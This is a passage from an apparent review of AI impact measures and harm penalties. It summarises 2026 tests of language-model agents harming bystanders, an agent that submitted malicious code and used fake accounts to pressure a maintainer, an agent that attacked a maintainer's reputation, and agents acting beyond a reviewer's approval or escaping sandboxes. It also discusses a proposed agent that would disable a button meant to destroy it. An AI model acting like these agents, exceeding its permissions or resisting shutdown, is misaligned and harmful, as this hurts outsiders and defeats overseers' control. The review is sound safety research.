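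The original theorems are also limited to optimal behaviour. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extend the analysis to agents that choose less than optimally, including some that learn from experience. Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to such extensions too.

An agent with no prospect of gaining control can still have reason to cause harm. For example, a warehouse agent might save time by poisoning a river. Power is therefore a more likely motive for the strongest agents, while weaker ones are more likely to cause harm by accident or to save time or effort. This is awkward for AUP, because Turner was most optimistic about it for agents less capable than humans.

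### Turner's later reservations

Turner has since added a warning to these posts, which treat a reward function as specifying what an agent wants. He now calls this a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of how AI works. During training, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network. This shapes the agent's goals but doesn't necessarily make the agent want reward.

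Turner has also changed his mind about studying optimal policies. In an online discussion, another researcher argued that the best possible behaviour in a world like ours is too complex to tell us anything about real systems. Turner disagreed at the time but later wrote that the critic was right and that not listening had been a serious error. He still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting about an agent that plans with its own internal goals, but he no longer thinks they describe agents trained on a given reward.

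These reservations weaken the link between the reward that designers write and the catastrophe that the conjecture predicts. They also weaken the conclusions people draw from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which makes the same assumption that the agent fully optimises the goal it was given. A trained agent might care about features that its reward left out, or ignore features that it included. The reservations apply less to accidental harm, since an agent can misjudge the effects of its actions whatever its goal.

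## Harm to bystanders in tests of language-model agents

If Turner's reservations are right, the reward that designers write is weak evidence of whether a trained agent will care about other people. Researchers can instead give the agent a chance to harm a bystander and record what it does, as several teams did in 2026 with agents built on large language models. They measured disregard for others but not attainable utility, so the estimates below of how attainable utility would have changed are inferred from each test's design. The harms were small or simulated, and none was close to a catastrophe.

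### Animals in a tractor's path

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model will use fuel to spare an animal. The model directs two tractors that gather corn on a simulated farm. An autopilot drives, but when something blocks the route it stops and asks the model what to do. Driving over an animal or a hay bale carries no penalty. Swerving usually uses 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200, although 22% of detours use no extra fuel. Hitting a rock uses 10 units and dents the tractor, so the rocks show whether a model understands the penalties. All nine models avoided almost every rock.

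The instructions never mention the animals. One version says that the crew's score includes its morality but doesn't define "morality", and the other version leaves this out. The table shows how often each model kept driving when something blocked its way.

| Model | Animals, with moral instruction | Hay bales, with moral instruction | Animals, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
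| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | Not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

Without the moral instruction, every model drove over every animal it met. DeepSeek V3.1 considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, but found "no downside to driving over the pig". Sparing them would have reduced the harvest little, since with the moral instruction GPT-5.6 Terra killed 3 animals in 712 encounters and still harvested more of its own corn than any other model.

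Some models ran over more animals when a detour used more fuel. Sonnet 5 ran over 17% of animals when the detour used 1 extra unit of fuel and 39% when it used 8. But fuel use can't be the whole explanation, because some models also killed animals when the detour used no extra fuel. Brazilek and colleagues interpreted the transcripts of these cases as showing nonchalance rather than cruelty.

The effect of the moral instruction also depended heavily on other details of the test. Removing four bullet points on operating the tractor from the full instructions, none of which mentioned animals, lowered Sonnet 5's rate from 18% to about 3% and Gemini's from 39% to about 4%. Adding harmless filler of the same length in their place did not change these lower rates. Switching off step-by-step reasoning raised Haiku 4.5's rate from 4.5% to 94.3%.

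The models could avoid killing animals when the instructions listed the treatment of animals as part of the score: Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 each killed fewer than 1%. By contrast, the general moral instruction made no significant difference to how much corn the models stole from a neighbour's field. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this is because the game stops the tractor at each animal and spells out the choice, but never does so for the theft. These prompts may also make the models look safer than they would be in real use, where an agent seldom gets a message that someone is in the way.

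Other features of the test may exaggerate the models' disregard for the animals. The models were told to treat the shift as real, but some called it a game, and a model might take the statement that flattening things is free as permission to do so. Many of the nine models are also old or small. In a separate run with the moral instruction, the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 drove over only 0.6% of animals.

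If the auxiliary goals were about corn and fuel, killing an animal would hardly change the agent's attainable utility. A tractor that stops with 204 units of fuel still has 204 if the model drives on and 202 if it swerves, a difference of about 1%. Fuel never ran out in practice, so either choice left enough for the harvest. Killing the animal also brings a slight gain, because it can't block the tractor again. AUP would therefore give the agent almost no reason to spare the animal. If the goals instead gave random scores to every arrangement of the farm, as in Turner's small grid worlds, the death would put many arrangements out of reach and the penalty could be large.

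### Favours that break other teams' services

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested agents whose actions could harm people who were absent, whereas the tractor's victims are in plain view. Two agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in the same collection of software. Alice's task requires a change to a file that only Bob can edit, and under the rules she should send such requests to a reviewer. After two practice tasks, the reviewer stops responding. Bob can make the change himself, though nobody tells him to help or rewards him for it.

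Some of the tasks are traps, in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's service. In one, Alice needs a larger page size. Bob can raise everyone's limit from 100 to 1,000, which changes how other teams' services behave, or he can add a separate setting for Alice. Either change completes her task, and every trap has a harmless solution that completes the task.

Across four models, the agents did such favours in 47% of tasks, and 44% of their favours on trap tasks harmed an absent team. The harmful share varied greatly by model. For Gemini 3.7 Flash it was 75%, or 43% if the practice tasks had shown the reviewer rejecting harmful changes. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 the corresponding figures were 0% and 1.4%.

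Some of this harm was unintended. The tests that agents could run still passed after a harmful change, and the agents learned only their own results, so Bob may not have known that he had broken anything. But Sonnet 5.5 had the same information and nearly always found a harmless solution, which suggests that the other models could have avoided much of the harm by taking more care.

Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm done by one of the models, GPT-6 Luna, either by penalising favours that harmed the absent team or by reporting the damage after each task. One kind of report listed the recently edited files whenever something broke, and the other identified the exact change responsible. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for 200 trap tasks in each condition.

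| Condition | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | Tasks Alice completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68 | 87 | 155 |
| Penalty for harm | 34 | 107 | 141 |
| Report listing edited files | 42 | 123 | 166 |
| Report identifying the cause | 36 | 138 | 167 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, while Alice completed 14 fewer tasks, a modest fall of 9%. The number of harmless favours rose because Bob often switched to a safer way of helping. He also became overcautious at times. In one matched pair of runs, without the penalty, Bob made a harmless change to how long a service kept its logs. With the penalty, he only endorsed the proposal and left the change to the missing reviewer.

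Reporting the exact cause reduced harm almost as much as the penalty did, and Alice completed more tasks than with no intervention. The penalised agents also received repeated feedback about harm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. All three interventions relied on hidden tests of the absent teams' services, so someone had to know in advance who might be harmed and how to detect that harm.

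When the researchers gave agents a stricter rule, to edit only what their own tasks required, the favours stopped but Alice could complete none of her tasks. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86% to 61% of tasks but left the harmful share at about 44%, because Bob could still see the requests and acted on them. Keeping the reviewer available produced the best outcome, with no favours and Alice completing 93% of her tasks.

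Breaking an absent team's service would probably have left Bob's attainable utility almost unchanged, because his own tasks did not depend on it. He completed about 98% of them. Even an auxiliary goal of keeping the service running might not have protected it, because Bob owned the file and could have reversed the change with another edit. The agent that locks a town's residents indoors and keeps the keys is in a similar position. Unlike AUP, the penalty in the experiment counted the harm itself.

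### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, an agent acted against real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had been given a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

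UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the run, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained the attack. They restarted the run from just before the malicious submission and used a program to imitate the internet so that nothing could reach a real person. They also edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected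 with the exercise.

The edits did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay even with all 16 in place. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four edits were enough to make it more likely than not to say that attacking would be harmful and outside the exercise. A further edit that explicitly told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 replays.

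So a mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated can't fully explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, favouring whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Of the six other models in the replays, from Anthropic and OpenAI, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that this would harm real people.

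A larger test used 100 invented hacking exercises, all simulated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1%. When Mythos 5 did not try, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5 and several others mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

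The low rates for newer Anthropic models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because these models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's rate is uncertain because its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might behave differently on the real internet. The tests are also limited to hacking exercises, in which attacking computers is the assigned task.

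Unlike the deaths on the farm, this attack would probably have raised the agent's attainable utility if it had succeeded, because access to more computers helps with many goals. AUP might therefore have penalised it. If the attack had a 5% chance of success, and success would have doubled the agent's attainable utility for every auxiliary goal, the scaled penalty would have been 0.05. But this penalty would be for the gain in access, so it would be the same for a real maintainer as for a simulated one, as long as the real one was no more likely to get the agent switched off. Whether the maintainer was real also made no difference to Mythos 5 in the replays.

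### Other tests and incidents

A test that counts only harm can make an incompetent agent look safe, since an agent that achieves nothing harms few people. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents given harmless requests, therefore checks separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it caused a particular harm, and hides both checks from the agent. The main measure of harm is the share of tasks in which the agent both completed the task and caused the harm, and a companion measure gives the share it completed safely. Some harms, such as deleting data that the agent needs, would lower its attainable utility, while others, such as exposing a stranger's records, probably wouldn't.

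*SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. The instructions look harmless, but carrying them out would endanger someone, for example because of an allergy or a drug interaction. The agent can recognise the danger only by combining two facts that each seem harmless alone. According to the paper's subtitle, agents "know the harm between screens, and commit it anyway". An agent that orders the wrong food for an allergic guest can still order anything else afterwards, so its attainable utility would hardly change.

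Noticing a hidden harm and accepting a loss to avoid an obvious one may be different abilities. Brazilek and colleagues compared four models on the farm test and on an earlier test in which agents book trips that may involve cruelty to animals, with no warning of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the four on the trip-booking test and lowest on the farm test. A good score on one such test is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another.

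Harm to outsiders has also occurred in ordinary use. Anthropic cites an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. If the attack had worked, the agent would have been slightly better able to get its code accepted, but the damage to the maintainer's reputation would not in itself have affected what the agent could do.

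Cases in which a language-model agent harms bystanders during a test seem to be rare, at least among the kinds that Anthropic has looked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking exercises in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no other case as severe. It began the search by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that harmed someone without going online.

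## Penalising losses in other people's ability

A penalty could measure what other people, such as the bystanders in these tests, can still achieve, which would be more direct than AUP. Turner set this idea aside in 2018 as too complicated, and Shah objected that penalising every change in people's ability would rule out helping them.

Shah's objection disappears if only losses count. Let Hⱼ be H, the measure of how well people could still get what they value, for person j alone. The penalty is then

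Penalty(s, a) = Σⱼ max(Hⱼ(s, no-op) − Hⱼ(s, a), 0)

Teaching someone to read raises Hⱼ and carries no penalty. Poisoning the town lowers Hⱼ for every victim, whatever it does to the agent.

A penalty on people's losses can also deter the agent from disabling its off-switch, even if the penalty doesn't count gains, because overseers who can no longer switch the agent off have lost an ability. This works only if Hⱼ includes goals that involve stopping the agent.

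Turner's worry about complexity is harder to answer. Shah doubted that any impact measure could avoid relying on human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still leave the agent useful. A penalty on people's losses explicitly relies on human values, because someone has to supply Hⱼ.

### Giving the agent a share in other people's prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other agents' expected future reward to the agent's own. In their basic set-up, the agent works alone until it finishes, and then others use the world it has left behind. The agent has a list of possible value functions V, each of which gives the reward that someone could expect from a given state, and a probability P(V) for each. On its last step, it receives

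α₁ × r(s, a, s′) + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

where r is the task reward, s′ is the state in which the agent finishes, and the sum runs over the list. On earlier steps it receives only α₁ × r. The numbers α₁ and α₂, which the researchers call caring coefficients, set how much the agent's task and other people's prospects count. V can describe what people would actually achieve, given their habits and skills, whereas attainable utility assumes the best possible behaviour.

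In one test of this, two agents in a small grid world each have to make a box. Each needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory, and loses 1 point for every step. When α₂ is zero, the first agent leaves with the key, so the second can never finish. When α₂ is positive, the first agent puts the key back on its way out. At higher values it also carries extra wood to the factory for the second agent, even when the second could fetch the wood in the same number of steps or fewer.

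In another version, both agents work at the same time, and the second follows a fixed routine.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and saves the second agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. The larger the harm, the less an agent has to care about others to avoid it, which is encouraging for preventing catastrophes. However, the first agent already knew what the second wanted, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent could find this out.

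### The poisoned town again

Suppose 4,000 people drink the water that the warehouse agent might poison. Each can expect a value of 10 if they live and 0 if they die, and poisoning the water earns the agent 0.02 more task reward than safe disposal. In the table, α₁ is 1, every resident has the same probability in the agent's list, and there is no discounting.

| Plan | Task reward | Residents' average value | Total with α₂ = 0 | Total with α₂ = 0.01 |
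|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison the water | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Dispose of the drum safely | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.10 |

Any α₂ above 0.002 saves the town, which no value of λ could do under AUP. The agent can also read the manual on hazardous stock without penalty, because its own gains in ability are no longer penalised.

Averaging can make the deaths count for very little, though. If the agent's list gives equal probability to all eight billion people, losing 4,000 of them lowers the average by only 0.000005, and α₂ would have to exceed 4,000. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that sums over people instead of averaging, with a separate coefficient for each person. In that version, the deaths subtract 40,000 times the coefficient regardless of how many other people there are, so a coefficient of one in a million is enough.

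The basic formula also penalises the agent for harm only when it finishes, which may give it a reason never to finish. The researchers prove that this can't happen if every step brings a negative reward, the agent doesn't discount later rewards and some way of behaving always reaches an end. A warehouse agent that runs indefinitely would need the version in which the agents work simultaneously and it shares in other people's rewards at every step.

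### Whose later tasks?

A similar idea appears in work by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They reason that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. Each possible later task i consists of reaching one particular state of the world, and the agent earns an extra reward for keeping these tasks achievable:

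β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of task i, which is the same for every state. Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i. β sets how much later tasks matter, and D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

On its own, this reward would lead an agent in the sushi restaurant to take a customer's dish, since a later task might involve the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that did nothing during the current task. The real agent gets credit for a later task only when both agents have completed it, so in a predictable world it receives the smaller of their two values. It gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been anyway, so the method penalises only losses. Naiff and Goel describe it as a variant of relative reachability.

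When the researchers could calculate the reward exactly, the agent left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in three other small worlds. Without the imagined second agent, it took the sushi every time. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes, where an agent using an approximate version caused 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

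The later tasks could represent anyone's wishes, but Vᵢ measures how well the agent itself could carry them out. If unlocking takes two steps and γ is 0.99, an agent that locks a town's residents indoors loses only about 2% of the value of a task that requires them to be outside. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that later work could learn the distribution of tasks from human feedback. That would improve the choice of tasks, but the method would still measure the agent's own ability to do them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say their approach differs in this respect, because its value functions can belong to agents with other abilities.

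### Whom and what the agent has to know

Measuring other people's ability doesn't protect anyone the agent overlooks. If the list of value functions leaves out the distant town, the agent again gets no penalty for poisoning it. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define side effects by their effect on the agency of other agents in the same environment, so someone must also decide who those agents are. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues would make the list broad enough to include processes such as the climate and waterways. But a river has no goals, so someone would have to invent a value function for it.

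The agent must also estimate what people want and can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that it could learn this by watching its surroundings, using simulations or asking many people. They warn that if the estimates are wrong, we may believe the agent is protecting people's wellbeing when it isn't. They don't try to solve this problem. It seems to me the most serious practical obstacle to the repair, because an agent often knows least about the people it never deals with.

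Even accurate estimates may be hard to compare. If one resident's values run from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1,000, a plain sum protects the second a hundred times as strongly. In one example from the research, an agent's shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever anybody walks through. The agent goes around if it gives the owner a weight of 1, but if the weight is 10, it spends 50 points building a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too. Overestimating one person's distress could therefore restrict everybody else.

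### When one person's gain outweighs another's ruin

AUP can miss a loss in the agent's own ability when an equal gain cancels it. Summing over people can likewise let some people's gains cancel other people's losses. Suppose that poisoning the town also lets the warehouse cut its prices, and ten million customers each gain 0.01. The customers gain 100,000 in total and the 4,000 victims lose 40,000, so the sum rises by 60,000.

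| Rule for combining people | Change caused by the poisoning |
|---|---|
| Sum of everyone's value | +60,000 |
| Value of the worst-off person, if everyone starts at 10 | −10 |
| Value of the worst-off person, if someone is already at 0 | 0 |
| Losses only | −40,000 |

Under the sum, the agent has a reason to poison the town. Counting only the worst-off person's ability prevents this unless somebody is already at the lowest possible level, in which case further deaths make no difference. This rule also treats one death the same as 4,000.

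The losses-only rule does best here. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define it by replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. They compare the rules in a world where several agents take turns playing with a doll. An agent that maximises the expected value leaves the doll near most of the others, and one that considers the worst case moves it closer to whoever is furthest away. Under the losses-only rule, the agent leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

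The researchers point out that an agent following this rule might still do harm and then just enough good to balance it. This can happen when one value function represents a whole group, or when the agent compensates the person it has harmed. The rule can also miss harm when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a plan gives each of the 4,000 residents a 1% chance of dying and otherwise raises their value from 10 to 10.2. Each resident's expected value rises to about 10.1, so comparing expected values shows no loss, although about 40 people will die. Comparing the actual outcome with the baseline counts each death as a loss of 10, for a total expected loss of 400. Designers should therefore apply the rule to each possible outcome before averaging.

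### Making human power the objective

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) drops the task altogether and proposes an agent whose only objective is to maintain and increase people's power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from explicit axioms.

Their agent doesn't try to guess what anyone actually wants. It considers many goals a person might have, and uses a model of human behaviour to estimate C, the discounted chance that the person would attain each one. The power of person h is

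I_h = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over goals and ζ is greater than 1. With ζ at 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results, has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Because C lies between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the total by having extreme preferences.

The measure also accounts for people's mistakes. An agent that only maximised the number of options might overwhelm people with choices. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the best number of options is roughly (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably the person picks what they want. When b is 3 and ζ is 2, that is about 19 options.

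The agent then combines everyone's power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I_h)

The sum now runs over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. The 2025 paper sets ξ at 1, so a person with no choice adds 1 to the sum, a person with one bit of power adds 0.5, and an extremely powerful person adds almost nothing. Taking away somebody's last choice between two options raises the sum by 0.5. Giving more power to one other person who has one bit lowers the sum by less than 0.5, however much that person gains, so it can't make up for the loss.

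But gains to two other people can outweigh the first person's ruin. The 2026 paper proves that the protection holds against k others who start with 1 bit each only if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is 1 when ξ is 1. If two others each go from two options to more than four, P rises even though the first person is ruined.

The same arithmetic applies to the town. Suppose the 4,000 residents and the ten million customers each have eight options, or 3 bits, and the poisoning leaves every resident with 0 bits. The deaths add 4,000 × (1 − 1/8) = 3,500 to the sum. Giving each customer 0.3% more options would offset this. With ξ at 3.8 or more, no gain to the customers could offset the deaths.

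The value of ξ would have to be raised to about 33 to stop the agent from trading away one person's last choice for gains to everyone on Earth. At that value, the agent would cut eight billion people from four options each to two in order to give one person with no choice a choice between two options. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

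The choice of whom to count is especially important here because each person adds a positive amount to the sum. If the agent removed the dead from its list, killing someone would raise P. The agent must therefore keep victims on the list after they die. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human when their method covers very large groups.

There is little experimental evidence. In all five training runs in the 2025 paper, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could pass. The world contained only one person, so the experiment did not test trade-offs between people.

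Some of the behaviour predicted in the 2026 analysis is also worrying. The agent usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It may also disable the pause button if it expects a pause to greatly reduce people's power. Overseers might want to destroy the agent because its estimate of its own usefulness is wrong. Penalising the loss of their ability to stop it doesn't guarantee that they keep that ability, since the agent can judge the loss worthwhile.

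The post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* cautions that formal measures of power may be unsuitable for an AI agent to optimise. Heitzig and Potham share part of this concern. They have the agent favour actions that score well without always choosing the highest-scoring one, in case the measure misses something important about power.

### Helping a user at a bystander's expense

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about trade-offs between people. In its simulations, an assistant, a user and a bystander share small boards with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander earn their rewards independently, so neither has to lose for the other to win. Some assistants are trained to increase the user's empowerment, or control over the surroundings, and others to help with the user's inferred goal. An assistant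 counts as disempowering the bystander if the bystander ends up with less control than when the assistant acts at random.

The table gives the share of 100 randomly generated boards on which this happened.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
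| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the last row, assistants trained on the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the user. The researchers suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. Assistants trained on empowerment expected the bystander to move at random, which gave them less reason to intervene. Other assistants blocked passages or stood on the square the bystander needed to reach.

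Comparing the assistant with a random one makes some of these cases look worse than they would under the definition used here. On one board, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the assistant leaves the box in place, while a random assistant would sometimes have moved it. Doing nothing would not have freed the bystander, so a penalty with a no-op baseline would register no loss. Freezing the bystander or blocking a passage would still count as a loss.

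Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 boards where the assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose on 52% of these boards and did not change significantly on the rest. Across all 106 boards, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned less.

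A rule that penalises only the bystander's losses might disadvantage the user less, because the assistant would not have to improve the bystander's position beyond what it would have been anyway. The assistant would still need to know what the bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues note may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

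## Penalising harm itself

An agent can hurt people without reducing what they can do, for example by causing pain that soon passes. A penalty on lost ability would miss such harm, so some researchers measure how well off people end up and compare this with how well off they would otherwise have been.

### Shortfalls against a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, compare the agent's action with a default action, such as doing nothing. Let U be a person's utility, y the outcome of the agent's action a, and y* the outcome that the default action ā would have had for the same person in the same circumstances. The harm is

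h = expected value of max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

The expectation covers uncertainty about y*. Because of the max, only shortfalls count. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in the person's expected utility.

In their main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, half of whom would have recovered without it.

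| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% |

An agent that considers only recovery rates is indifferent between the treatments. Richens and colleagues have the agent maximise U − λh instead, where λ is now its aversion to harm. With any positive λ, the agent chooses Treatment 1.

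Benefits don't reduce h, but they still count in U, so a large enough benefit can outweigh a harm. Suppose we add up utility and harm over everyone affected by the poisoned water. The customers gain 100,000 and the residents lose 40,000, so the agent refuses to poison the town only if λ is above 1.5.

Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has made an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. Multiplying by 20 raises the average return to $2,000 but does about $158 of expected harm, because it also multiplies losses. A harm-averse assistant prefers the $10 trade once λ is above about 12. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the trade, and if its aversion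 is strong enough it cancels the investment, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them.

The main experiment applies the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model fitted to clinical trials, with no drug as the default. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and a λ of 100 lowered it to 17.3 mg. Near the best dose, giving up 2% of the average effect removed 90% of the expected harm. This reduction is the model's prediction, not a result measured in treated patients.

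Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, an objective based only on what happens will lead to needless harm in some environment. Two environments can have identical outcome statistics for every action but differ in which action kills people who would otherwise have lived. An agent with such an objective ranks the actions the same way in both environments, so it chooses wrongly in one of them. The same reasoning applies to AUP, because its penalty compares averages.

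The method therefore needs a causal model of who would have lived, which outcome statistics can't supply. Both treatments have a 20% death rate, so the figures are compatible with either treatment killing anywhere from none to 20% of patients who would otherwise have lived. The agent's own causal model may also be wrong. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that observers can study an agent's behaviour to put bounds on how much harm it expects to do under its own model.

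### The stolen golf clubs

Simple comparison fails when something else would have caused the same loss. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a minute later. Bob would have lost the clubs even if Alice had done nothing, so by the formula above she does him no harm.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a deadlier case. A military drone bombs one of two camps without knowing which holds refugees and which holds rebels who are about to kill them. It hits the refugees, who would have died anyway, yet most of us would say the drone harmed them. AUP would have the same fault even with an auxiliary goal about the refugees' survival, because its baseline includes the rebels' attack. Similarly, if two agents would each poison a town whenever the other held back, neither would make a difference compared with doing nothing.

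Beckers and colleagues say that an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues' test of causation lets us hold other facts as they actually were. Eve did not steal the clubs. If we hold that fixed and remove Alice's theft, Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice caused the loss. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with an extended formula that ignores Alice's effect on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that the formula has no rule for choosing which effects to ignore.

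The default level of utility separates harming people from failing to benefit them. Not giving a friend a set of golf clubs leaves the friend worse off than giving them would, but does no harm if the friend had no reason to expect the gift. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, though it also means that somebody has to decide what people are entitled to expect.

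The verdict can depend on which alternatives the model includes. In one example, a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its passenger, Bob. Beckers and colleagues call the injury harm, but not "strict" harm, if the only alternative was the worse crash. If the car could also have alerted Bob in time for him to avoid both the fence and the crash, the injury is strict harm. A manufacturer could get a more favourable verdict by leaving the alert out of the model.

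Richens and colleagues reply that the causal definition attributes harm to harmless actions. Suppose an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. A second sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. If we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer's inaction counts as harm under the definition, even though he could not have prevented the death. The calculation is also intractable except in simple models, a serious limitation for an agent that must evaluate many plans.

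### Adding up harm and comparing it

Measuring harm to one person still leaves the question of how to combine harms to many people. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue in *Quantifying Harm* that simply adding up everyone's expected harm can give inappropriate answers. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines two measures for each step in a sequence of decisions: the share of people whom an action leaves worse off than an alternative would, and the average size of their loss.

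Comparing the harm of actions in pairs can also produce a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in a reply also titled *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. The table gives an invented example of how this can happen when we count the people harmed. It lists the utility of each treatment for three equally common types of patient.

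| Patient type | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 2 |

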